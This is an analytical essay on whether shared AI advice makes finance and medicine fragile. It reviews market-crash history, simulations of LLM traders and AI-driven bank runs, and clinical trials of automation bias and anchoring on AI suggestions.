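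The cases should be newer than the models' training data, and their correct answers should come from test results or recorded outcomes rather than opinion, such as a biopsy or whether a loan was repaid. Researchers should estimate how difficult the cases are from a separate, varied group of people and models, because errors shared by the models being tested could otherwise be mistaken for difficulty. They should publish the results with and without correcting for difficulty, and compare people and models of similar accuracy.

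Even a perfect comparison of people with models would not measure the effect of advice, since people may correct a model's errors or adopt them. Spiro proposes an experiment in which randomly chosen forecasters get AI assistance and the rest do not. A study of systemic risk would need three groups: people without advice, people who all consult the same model, and people who consult models from different companies. Researchers would then count how often most people in each group made the same wrong decision.

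Such failures are rare, so the study would have to be large. It would need roughly 800 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a joint failure rate of 1% from one of 3%. If people sharing one model failed together more often than people without advice, that would provide the direct evidence of fragility that is now missing. Buying from several suppliers would give a hospital system or a credit market little protection if people using different companies' models failed together just as often as those sharing one.

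## Does shared AI advice steady or destabilise markets?

An investor's mistaken sale lowers the price that other investors see, which may lead their models to sell too. A doctor who misreads one scan, by contrast, does not change the next patient's scan. Shared errors could therefore do more harm in a market than elsewhere, as Gensler and Bailey, and the European Systemic Risk Board (2025), have warned. But investors can also profit by correcting wrong prices, so markets should become steadier if AI advice helps many of them spot these errors. The evidence on AI comes almost entirely from simulations and laboratory experiments, so older episodes are still the best guide to how real markets behave when many investors follow similar rules.

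### Three sell-offs that predate current AI

In October 1987, investors were managing $60–90 billion of American shares under portfolio-insurance formulas, according to *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026). Portfolio insurance was a rule for selling shares as they fell, to keep a client's losses within a limit. Suppose a fund has $100 million and must not drop below $80 million, and its rule is to hold shares worth three times the cushion between those two amounts. The cushion is $20 million, so the fund holds $60 million in shares. If shares fall by 10%, the fund loses $6 million and the cushion shrinks to $14 million. The fund may now hold only $42 million in shares but still has $54 million in them, so it must sell $12 million.

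One fund can do this without harm, but when many do it, their sales push the price down and the rule tells them to sell again. If each 1% fall causes selling that lowers the price by a further κ%, then

total fall = first fall / (1 − κ)

A 4% fall becomes 8% at κ = 0.5 and 20% at κ = 0.8. On 19 October 1987, US share prices fell by more than a fifth. Economists still dispute how much of that fall portfolio insurance caused.

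In August 2007, quantitative funds had similar holdings because they chose them with similar statistical models, and they had often borrowed money to buy them. When some funds sold, prices moved against the others, whose losses forced them to sell as well. The disruption mainly affected the shares these funds traded, not the market as a whole.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 took minutes. According to the joint investigation by the two American market regulators, one fund company's program was selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to a share index, at a pace based on trading volume regardless of price. Fast-trading programs bought some of the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and caused the selling program to speed up. The crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, as Ross and colleagues note.

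None of these events required a sophisticated model. In 1987 and 2010, the trouble came from rules about when and how fast to sell. In 2007, it came from funds holding much the same investments because they had similar opinions about what to own. Either problem can occur without the other.

### Shared advice on rents

Shared advice can also move prices together without a crash. RealPage, an American software company, recommends rents to landlords, who decide whether to charge them. Its software drew on confidential rent and vacancy data from competing landlords, so the advice each landlord received partly reflected its rivals' figures.

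In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), Calder-Wang and Kim compared American apartment buildings whose managers used pricing software between 2005 and 2019 with buildings whose managers didn't. Users charged lower rents than non-users in downturns and higher rents in booms. But the pattern of rents fitted coordination between users better than independent pricing, and Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination raised mark-ups by about $25 per apartment a month. In *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost to tenants in buildings that used pricing algorithms at $70 a month. The two figures differ so much because each depends on a model of what landlords would otherwise have charged.

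The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, accusing it of helping landlords avoid competing. In November 2025, the department proposed a settlement in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. RealPage would stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, and could train its models on their private data only once it was at least 12 months old. Landlords could keep using the same software, because the settlement would restrict the information behind its recommendations.

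### Language models as traders

Ross and colleagues put real language models into a simulated market and split each order into two parts. The first part responds to the gap between a share's price and its true value. If a share worth $120 trades at $100, a sensible trader buys, which pushes the price towards $120. The second part reflects everything else, such as recent price movements or an analyst's opinion. If the second parts move together across traders, they don't fully average out however many traders there are, and what remains is the floor in the variance formula.

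Ross and colleagues tested whether AI models' trades move together by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios and averaging five answers from each model to each scenario. They removed the part of each order that the price gap explained and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, whether capability was measured by users' ratings or by a test of knowledge and reasoning. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging across more models could not reduce the variance of the remainder below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. This implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models, so averaging even an unlimited number of them would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

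The link with capability is based on only 21 pairs of models, and each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model can shift many of the results. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their correlations even if they shared a bias. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder is not always a mistake, since reacting to a price trend can be sensible.

They then simulated 100 rounds of trading in a single share. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and dropped to 90 after two thirds. Some traders bought and sold at random. The others were all copies of one language model, which saw the price and a rough estimate of the true value. As these copies replaced random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. Once no random traders were left, the average gap between price and true value was 1.33 for a Gemini model,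 1.69 for Claude Haiku and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet. Sonnet was the most capable of the three, but it traded the most cautiously, so its copies corrected errors more slowly.

So identical advice can steady a market, at least when the advice is right. But random traders are easy to beat because they have no estimate of the true value, and human investors usually have one. The experiment also never put more than one kind of language model in the market at a time, so it can't show whether a mixture would have done better.

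In a further experiment, every model read eight market comments before each round. When the comments pointed in different directions, all three models always traded the right way. In another condition, all eight comments said that the estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high and told the models to trade on a lower one. If the share was worth 120 and cost 100, a model following this advice would value it at 92 to 96 and sell when it should buy. Sonnet traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, Haiku 54% and Gemini 68%. With language models making every trade, the average gap between price and value reached five to seven times its level in a market of random traders. Price swings grew as language models replaced random traders even when the comments were harmless, though for Haiku and Gemini they grew faster when the comments were false.

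This experiment doesn't isolate the danger of a shared model, because every trader also read the same comments. Human traders who believed the comments would have sold too, but the experiment didn't include any. Ross and colleagues' equations imply that mixing models from different companies would remove the errors specific to each company's models but not those that come from a shared source. If the equations are right, investors using different AI models would still need different sources of news to avoid making the same errors.

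### Shared opinions and shared selling rules

In a market with only one share, an investor who sells can only hold cash. Kohli simulated a market with 20 shares, where investors can also move money from one share to another. In the simulation, a few AI providers supply the agents that manage clients' savings. Each agent forms an opinion of the shares, adjusts the client's portfolio, checks its risk and places orders without waiting for approval.

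In the simulation, 40% of the variation in an agent's opinions is personal to the client, and the rest comes from the provider's model. Of the model's part, 48% is common to all providers, a figure that Kohli took from Ross and colleagues. Kohli based the providers' shares on the use of AI chatbots in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of the total, so two clients picked at random have a 66% chance of using the same provider. The correlation between two clients' opinions is then

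0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49

and the effective number of independent investors can't exceed 1/0.49, or about 2.0, even with millions of clients. Dividing the clients among countless small providers would raise it only to 3.5.

Automatic safety rules, rather than these shared opinions, drove the market-wide falls. Half of the agents cut a client's shareholdings when prices became too volatile, and 30% halved them after a loss of 15%. All agents measured volatility in the same way, so they sold together, as portfolio insurers did in 1987. The shared opinions crowded clients into the same shares, much as funds were crowded in August 2007. But they took little money out of the market as a whole, because an agent usually buys one share with money from selling another.

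Kohli measured the danger by how large a five-day fall the agents' own trading caused, using the size that was exceeded only 1% of the time. This was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Kohli also simulated an older type of automated adviser, which uses the same opinions but reviews each client once a month, on staggered dates. The AI agents' falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large, but this ratio is uncertain. At a 5% market share, the estimate was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79.

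Kohli then tried several remedies with agents managing 5% of the market:

| Remedy | Change in the worst five-day falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% |
| More personal opinions | +6% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Limiting the agents' daily trading in a rush | −35% |
| Giving clients different selling rules | −52% |
| Spread trades, trading limit and different rules together | −63% |
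| All three, plus ten providers and more personal opinions | −62% |

The 63% reduction had no measurable cost to clients, and it stayed between 59% and 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. With the other two measures in place, the trading limit took effect on 0.7% of days instead of 14.6%.

The best remedy depended on the rule that caused the selling. When every agent responded to volatility, giving clients different rules cut the worst falls by 65%, while spreading trades over five days cut them by 19%. When every agent responded to losses, spreading trades cut the worst falls by 34%, while different rules had no clear effect. Clients with different mixes of shares and cash reach a 15% loss on different days, so their sales were already less synchronised.

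### How far Kohli's result depends on the model

Diversifying providers did not reduce ordinary sell-offs, but it limited the fall when one provider went wrong. Kohli made one provider's agents too pessimistic for five days and measured how far the market fell. The fall was 1.05% when the provider had 80% of clients, 0.67% when it had 40%, and 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the same false pessimism reached all providers, the market fell by 1.2% to 1.3% however clients were divided among them. This agrees with what Ross and colleagues' equations imply about shared commentary.

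So the claim that shared opinions don't cause market-wide selling holds only while those opinions are about which shares to own. If a dominant model advised everyone to leave the stock market, its clients would all sell at once, even without an automatic rule. Kohli's agents seldom give such advice in normal conditions, but they follow equations, so we can't infer from them whether language models would give it in a panic.

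The simulation also assumes that selling four times as much moves a price only twice as far. This square-root rule, common in research on trading, keeps sales and price falls from driving each other without limit. When Kohli made the price fall in proportion to sales and gave every agent selling rules, the worst falls rose from 3.1% to 10.5% as the agents' share of the market grew from 5% to 20%. The model represents other investors only through its price rule, so nobody deliberately buys bargains during a fall or sells early to get ahead of the agents.

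Kohli also replayed real share prices with agents managing 10% of the market. In the crash of 2020, the agents added 8.6 percentage points to a fall of 39.7%. In 2008, they made the final fall 1.5 points smaller, because they sold early and started buying again before prices reached the bottom. Agents that follow the same rules may deepen a sudden crash but do little harm in a long decline.

Because the agents trade without approval, the results apply to decision support only if clients accept advice quickly. Clients who took a few days to decide would spread out the selling, much as the rule that divides trades over five days does. But Kohli assumes that clients consult their agents more after large price movements, and anxious clients might also approve sales faster.

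### A fragility index

Kohli's results give a supervisor little reason to judge the danger of a market-wide sell-off by counting AI providers. Kohli proposes a fragility index instead:

index = 10,000 × Y × σ × √q / (1 − κ)

Here q is how much the agents' combined daily trading varies, as a fraction of the market's normal volume. Y is how strongly trades move prices, σ is the market's daily volatility, and κ is how much selling triggers further selling, as in the portfolio insurance example. The index doubles if the agents' trading becomes four times as variable, or if κ rises from 0 to 0.5.

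To test the index, Kohli created 240 artificial markets with different providers, rules and trading conditions. Kohli calculated the index from the first half of each market's history and used it to predict the worst falls in the second half. On 80 markets held out for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in the size of those falls. The agents' share of the market explained 23%, and the concentration of providers explained none.

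Leaving κ out made no difference, because selling triggered little further selling in these markets. The predictions were still rough, with an average error of 0.39 percentage points when the typical fall was 0.87%. The test also favoured the index, because the artificial markets followed the same price rule that Kohli used to derive it. In a real market, Y is uncertain, and no supervisor yet has a figure for the combined trading of AI agents.

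### Experiments in which AI herds less than people

Neither simulation compares AI with human investors, who sometimes cause bubbles and panics by copying one another. Hansen and Lee (2025), of the US Federal Reserve, made this comparison in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* by repeating a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals traded an asset one after another. Each trader had a private clue about the asset's value and could see what earlier traders had done. A trader who ignored the clue and copied the others was herding.

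Hansen and Lee gave the task to four language models and averaged their results. Across versions of the experiment, the models traded on their own clue 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models disregarded their clue because of earlier trades in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people, and when the models did so, they traded against the trend. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles.

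In some ways the models relied too much on their own clues, since earlier trades also contain information. When Hansen and Lee added instructions on how to make the most profit, the models did follow others when it was profitable, though still not readily. They were also sensitive to irrelevant details. The original experiment used neutral colours for good and bad clues, but when red stood for good news and green for bad, the models made very few rational choices. A firm that writes different instructions might therefore get quite different behaviour from the same model.

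The experiment is about imitation, but investors can act alike without copying each other. Each trader in the experiment received a separate clue, whereas investors who rely on one shared model are all wrong whenever the model is. Hansen and Lee say they did not study this kind of monoculture. Their result is compatible with everything Ross and colleagues found.

The result also comes from calm conditions. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents defer to one another more under stress, when herding would matter most.

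Results from other laboratory markets conflict on how rational AI traders are. Hansen and Lee cite an experiment by Henning and colleagues in which language models priced an asset close to its true value. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders in a simulated market had many human biases and acted on their expectations more directly than people do. *Machine Spirits* (2026) placed six traders in a simple market for fifty periods and found that different language models behaved very differently. Such differences could help steady a market, but only if investors use a range of models.

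### Runs on funds and banks

In a run, investors withdraw their money because they expect others to do so, and a sound institution can fail as a result. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank research bulletin, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated a run on an investment fund with two types of AI investor. One type learned by trial and error from rewards (reinforcement learning), and the other was a language model.

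The reinforcement learners all withdrew, even when the fund was strong enough to survive without them. For example, if staying in the fund pays 2 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, staying is worth 1.8 on average, while leaving always pays 1. But an investor that moves its estimate halfway towards each new result would lower it from 1.8 to 0.9 after one failure, and would then prefer to leave. Like the doctors who give up on the better drug after a bad start, it would then see no more results that could correct its estimate. When all the investors learn this way, they end up withdrawing together and are all worse off.

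The language models never withdrew from a strong fund. Their behaviour was unpredictable when the fund was in middling condition, meaning it would survive if most investors stayed and fail if most left. Economic theory allows either outcome in that case, and identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do. Giving each language model its own imprecise information about the fund made their predictions more similar and led them to act alike. This had no effect on the reinforcement learners.

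Language models look much less safe in another simulation. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) had 15 copies of a language model act as a bank's depositors for 12 rounds. The bank could survive if they left their money in. It failed in 27 of 35 runs (77%), and it failed every time with four of the seven models tested. In a similar simulation of lenders deciding whether to renew a company's loans, 83% of runs ended in default.

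The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Fu and colleagues chose a bank that could either survive or fail, comparable to the middling funds that made language models unpredictable in the ECB study. Their depositors also had twelve chances to leave, and each withdrawal forced the bank to sell assets at a discount, which gave the remaining depositors more reason to leave.

Another feature of the design may have raised the failure rate. Depositors stated a probability of withdrawing instead of choosing whether to withdraw, and the program then drew the action at random. A depositor who put the probability at only 10% in every round would have a 72% chance of withdrawing at some point. Mild doubts could therefore cause a bank to fail in this simulation when they might not in reality.

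The rules mattered here too. When depositors could form a coalition whose members promised not to withdraw without notice, the failure rate dropped from 77% to 26%. Promises worked best when many depositors made them early, before withdrawals began to cause more withdrawals. Fewer depositors committed at the start when they were paid to do so than when they were not.

### How much AI investors actually use

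All these AI traders acted without human approval, which few real ones can do yet. Christine Lagarde, the president of the ECB, said in autumn 2026 that 5% of surveyed asset managers gave AI full or partial autonomy over investment recommendations or trades, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, but mostly with limited autonomy. The Bank of England's Sarah Breeden said in *Agents of change* that trading firms use autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research, but warned that this could change quickly.

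*Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (Weistroffer, November 2026), an ECB paper, is the most recent overview. It draws on surveys and evidence from banks and investment funds. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper finds that banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. They depend on a few model and cloud providers, which could expose them to the same failure even when they use AI for different tasks. About 20% of EU companies of all kinds used some form of AI in 2025, up 6.5 percentage points in a year.

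These figures show that institutions share suppliers, but not that they make similar trades. The surveys also use different definitions and questions, so Weistroffer warns against comparing their results directly, and the paper calls for better data on how firms use AI.

Older forms of automation are already widespread. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic trading with machine learning accounts for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other large markets. This is compatible with the 5% figure for asset managers, which counts firms rather than trades, because a few very active firms can account for most of the volume. Since this kind of trading is already common, the behaviour of trial-and-error learners may matter sooner than that of language models.

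Small investors may follow AI advice in larger numbers. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors, in which 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% said they used them to help with portfolio decisions. The survey does not show how often they followed the AI's suggestions or how quickly.

### Market data that could settle the matter

Exchanges and regulators keep records of what investors ordered and when, but not why. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, reviewed research on AI trading agents and found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. An agent's explanation is weak evidence because it can differ from what led to the trade. Rerunning the agent may not help either, because it can make a different decision from the same information. US guidance on the models that banks use, revised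 in April 2026, does not cover generative AI.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to link each order to the model and version that advised it, the information the model had read, any automatic selling rule, and any change a person made. They could then compare investors with similar holdings on days when the market fell sharply:

- If Kohli is right, investors with the same selling rule should sell together even when they use different AI providers.
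- If shared information is the main danger, investors whose models read the same news should sell together whatever their rules and providers.
- If Hansen and Lee's findings carry over to real markets, investors who take AI advice should follow the crowd less than similar investors who don't.

To measure how shared AI advice affects market stability, researchers would need data covering several sudden falls, which are rare. Data from quiet periods would reveal little. In Kohli's simulation, agents managing 15% of the market made the worst five-day falls much larger but raised the market's yearly volatility only from 19.5% to 19.7%.

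An event in June 2026 may offer an earlier test. The Brussels Times reports that a US export-control order led one provider to suspend two advanced models, which abruptly cut off users in Europe. Access to one returned some weeks later. If advice from these models had been making European investors trade alike, their trades should have become less similar during the suspension and more similar afterwards, compared with the trades of investors who had never used the models. A lack of change would be harder to interpret, because users may have switched to another model that gave much the same advice.

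## Do experts stop looking once the machine has answered?

Most of the evidence on premature closure among experts comes from medicine, because researchers can test for it more directly there than in finance. They can give doctors a case with a known diagnosis, attach a wrong suggestion, and count how many doctors still find the right answer. Trading records show what investors bought and sold, but not what they considered beforehand.

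### How a case closes early

One case in a 2025 trial in Pakistan was a 55-year-old woman with trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse over the day. A blood test had found antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The researchers altered the AI's advice to suggest ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) reports that the advice also cited a muscle test that was not in the case file.

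The trial scored the doctors' answers but didn't record their reasoning. Early closure could have happened like this. A doctor who reads the suggestion first starts with ALS rather than a list of possible diseases. She looks for signs of ALS and finds some, because ALS also causes weakness and trouble swallowing. Drooping eyelids are unusual in ALS and the antibodies point to another disease, but by now she assumes the diagnosis is ALS unless something rules it out. She may put the eyelids down to tiredness and the blood test down to a laboratory error. Then she refers the patient to an ALS clinic, and nobody orders the test that would have settled the diagnosis.

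Psychologists call the first step anchoring: a number or an idea that people meet early pulls their later judgement towards it. Aubreville (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured this pull in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with AI advice. The analysis treats the final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × advice

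The weight a person gives the advice, w, is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they copy it. If a pathologist's own estimate is 40%, the advice is 70% and w is 0.3, the final estimate is 49%. The experts gave the advice moderate weight, and more when they were short of time.

People can also become more confident without looking again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their reading of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the rating, some had noticed a finding they had overlooked, and others trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

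Following a wrong suggestion is different from missing something that the software failed to flag. A radiologist may examine a marked spot in the left lung and overlook an unmarked tumour in the right one. Nobody has accepted or overridden advice about that tumour, so the record looks like that of a normal scan. The mistake may be discovered only when the patient returns with symptoms. Hospital alarm systems create the same danger when they miss a patient who is getting worse. Most experiments with planted errors test wrong suggestions, so much less is known about unflagged findings.

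### Experiments with planted errors

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

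| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so some of the gap may be because right advice helped. The radiologists also had little time to learn that the supposed AI was wrong in nearly a third of the later cases.

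In this experiment, experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found that experience could remove it. Nine readers checked 20 scans for bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI, and some of the AI's marks were false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when they saw the marks. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times, although each group supplied only 30 readings per condition. Rejecting a false mark may also be easier than correcting a wrong rating, since the reader knows exactly where to look.

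Jabbour and colleagues (2023) measured how clinicians performed with and without AI advice. Bihorac recounts that 457 clinicians in 13 American states judged cases of acute respiratory failure, and that systematically biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from their unaided level. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to help. Such an explanation can direct a doctor's attention to the area that misled the model.

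The trial with the ALS suggestion, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered suggestions. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

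These averages include the three cases whose advice was sound. If the physicians with flawed advice did as well on those as the other group, they were right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. The advice was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

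Aubreville's pathology experiment found a milder effect. Pathologists abandoned a correct independent judgement after wrong AI advice at a rate of 7%, but performance improved overall. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, though it seems to have made them more damaging. Experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, and those who felt more confident in their assisted answers relied on it more.

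Clinicians may not notice when AI advice misleads them. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) review a 2023 experiment in which misleading advice contributed to nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI. The clinicians were more accurate overall with AI, and in interviews they denied it had misled them. A hospital that asks its staff whether they still check the software's answers could therefore get honest but wrong replies.

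### Detection after routine use

Relying on software might also weaken a doctor's search when the software is off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this at four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 of these examinations. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

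A drop of six points is large for a measure that predicts later cancers. But the study was observational, so something besides AI may have changed between the two periods. The data contain 795 colonoscopies from the earlier period and 1,382 from the later one, with and without AI, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced, although that difference could be chance. If the software helps at all, this suggests either that the patients or working conditions had changed, or that the doctors were also searching less carefully when they used AI.

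The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were paying less attention, or whether either effect would last beyond three months. A trial could answer those questions by randomly choosing which doctors got the software and then testing all of them without it. The answers matter for systemic risk because an outage at a single supplier would leave all its users searching unaided on the same day.

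### Trials in which AI helped

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists three ways to use AI in breast screening: it can replace one of the two radiologists who usually read each mammogram, sort the images by risk, or advise a radiologist during the reading. Sweden's MASAI trial, which tested AI in routine screening with more than 105,000 women, combined sorting with advice. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest risk scores, with the software marking suspicious areas. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

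Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. False alarms were about equally common, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. These figures alone don't rule out early closure, because the radiologists could have found more of the cancers the AI marked while missing more of those it didn't.

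Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, including tumours that the first screening missed. If radiologists had stopped searching outside the marked areas, interval cancers should have become more common. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that there were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. The difference could be chance, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more interval cancers in the AI group. A large rise in missed cancers is therefore unlikely, even though a second radiologist no longer checked most of the images.

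The results of MASAI and the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues are compatible, because advice that is rarely wrong can help on average even if it does great harm when it is wrong. The very experienced radiologists in that experiment rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly after right suggestions and 45.5% after wrong ones. If they would have rated 75% correctly without advice, advice would raise their average as long as fewer than about 20% of suggestions were wrong. Their remaining errors would be concentrated in the cases where the AI erred, and so would the errors at every other hospital using the same software.

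Trials with language models also found benefits. In one described by NEJM Clinician, 92 doctors worked through five complex cases, and those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those with conventional resources alone. An earlier trial on diagnosis had found no significant benefit from an ordinary chatbot. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) repeated that test with the same cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. Scores rose from 75% to between 82% and 85%, mainly because very poor answers became rarer. But in 8% of the cases where doctors answered first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell after they saw the AI's advice.

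Zöller and colleagues reported in *PNAS* in 2025 that combining physicians' diagnoses with those of language models brought a benefit. The physicians had written down their diagnoses without seeing the models' lists, and the researchers combined the lists by calculation afterwards. Because no physician could anchor on a model's answer, the physicians' errors stayed independent, which made their contributions useful. A hospital that shows its doctors the model's list first shouldn't expect the same gain.

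### A built-in challenger

Software can also search for reasons to doubt its own first answer. Microsoft's MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors working through a case together. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system asks questions and orders tests step by step, whereas most medical AI receives all the information at once. One doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, another chooses tests, a third checks costs and a fourth checks consistency. The fifth, "Dr. Challenger", acts as an appointed devil's advocate, as some human groups have. It points out findings that the leading diagnosis doesn't explain and proposes tests that could prove it wrong.

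Microsoft published its results in *Science* in October 2026. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials.

The Chinese outlet 字母榜 (2026) retells one of the study's cases in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名*. A patient had been falling for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and settled on a vague mixture of causes. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to a past stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, tested the patient's vitamin C level and diagnosed scurvy.

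It isn't clear how much of this success is due to the challenger. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported that OpenAI's o3 model solved 78.6% of the cases on its own and 81.9% as a panel of five roles, a gain that was not statistically significant. Combining several panels raised the figure to 85.5%, which was a statistically significant gain. Across models from several companies, the average gain was 11 percentage points, and weaker models gained the most. When the researchers read cases where the panel and plain o3 disagreed, they found the panel often looked for contrary evidence and changed course, while plain o3 seemed to stick to its first impression. But none of the five versions they tested left out only the challenger.

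All five roles also use the same model. If it lacks information about a disease, the challenger is unlikely to bring it up, however hard it argues against the leading diagnosis. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that accuracy depends heavily on the underlying model and that the panel adds little in emergency cases.

The comparison with physicians has limits too. Each physician worked alone, whereas in practice many would have sent such patients to a specialist. In the 2025 version, every patient had a disease, so the researchers couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. The study also compared doctors with MAI-DxO instead of asking them to use it. It shows that software can keep a case open for longer, but not that doctors will do so after reading its conclusion. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare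 the system's recommendations with those of doctors there.

### Recording a judgement first and other designs

Doctors could guard against anchoring by recording their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Everett and colleagues compared this order with the reverse in their trial of 70 clinicians. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%. The three-point difference could be due to chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9%.

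Answering first may still be useful. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so clinicians who followed it closely usually gained. Answering first can lower accuracy in ordinary cases but help when the advice is wrong. The researchers planted no errors in the advice, so they measured the lost accuracy but not the protection.

They also found anchoring in the opposite direction, from clinician to AI. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. This happened even though the AI had been instructed to disregard the clinician's answers. A doctor who tells the software what she thinks may therefore get her own opinion back and mistake it for independent confirmation. A simple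 remedy, in principle, is to store the doctor's answer where the model can't read it until it has produced its own.

General warnings seem to offer little protection. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable. A warning about the particular case may work better. In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three language models from different families rated the advice. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the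 others, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The planted errors probably made the traffic light seem to work better than it would in practice. The researchers wrote the mistakes themselves, so there was no particular reason for the three other models to make them too. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when a model makes a mistake of its own, others often make the same one, so the light could well be green even though the answer is wrong.

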